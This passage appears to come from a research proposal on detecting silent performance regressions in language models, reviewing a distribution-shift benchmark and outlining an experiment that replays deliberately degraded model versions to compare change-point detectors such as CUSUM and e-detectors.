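*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) builds streams of 9,000 user requests with a change planted at a random point between requests 3,000 and 5,000, either abruptly or over 1,000 requests. When five kinds of request absent from the training data entered the stream, the model's accuracy on the requests it chose to answer fell by 6.0 points. Accuracy fell by 9.5 points when two pairs of labels swapped meanings. A switch from Portuguese to English changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, so that stream tests whether a monitor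 overreacts to a harmless change. These streams are only a partial template for testing the detection of silent regressions, because they change the data and keep the model fixed, while such a test needs to change the model and keep the data fixed.

For language models, the experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an open model and 400 slices with questions that a program can grade. Decide beforehand how large a loss in how large a slice matters, a choice for which Singh and colleagues recommend consulting experts in the field.
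2. Make about ten altered versions. Some should damage four related slices, some a whole kind of task, and some every slice a little. Others should combine gains with losses, or change only the style of the answers.
3. Measure each version's true loss in every slice on a large separate set of questions. Training a model to fail at Nordic medical questions may also damage slices that nobody meant to touch.
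4. Run all versions and the original side by side for 60 days on ordinary servers, with the same fresh prompts each day. Include days with a deliberately stricter grader.
5. Build each replay from days of the original followed by days of one altered version, with the switch on a random date. Keep each day's scores together, so that noise shared between slices survives.
6. Give the same replays to the overall average, separate CUSUMs, Chan's procedure, higher criticism, ocd, a group test and the e-detectors. Set their thresholds on other recordings of the original, so that all have the same false-alarm rate.

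The researchers should then report how often and how quickly each detector raises an alarm, how many of the slices it flags are actually damaged, and how it responds to the harmless changes. Estimating a detection rate of 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 replays. But replays of a single altered version all share the same pattern of damage, so the researchers need several separately trained versions for each kind of regression before they can infer much about future updates.

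At 100 prompts per slice a day, the original and ten altered versions would produce about 26 million answers. That is far fewer than the 416 million the log-probability researchers generated for their benchmark, though most of those were at most five tokens long. Scoring their altered models slice by slice could be an inexpensive first step, and would show whether small changes to a model's weights tend to cause sparse losses at all.
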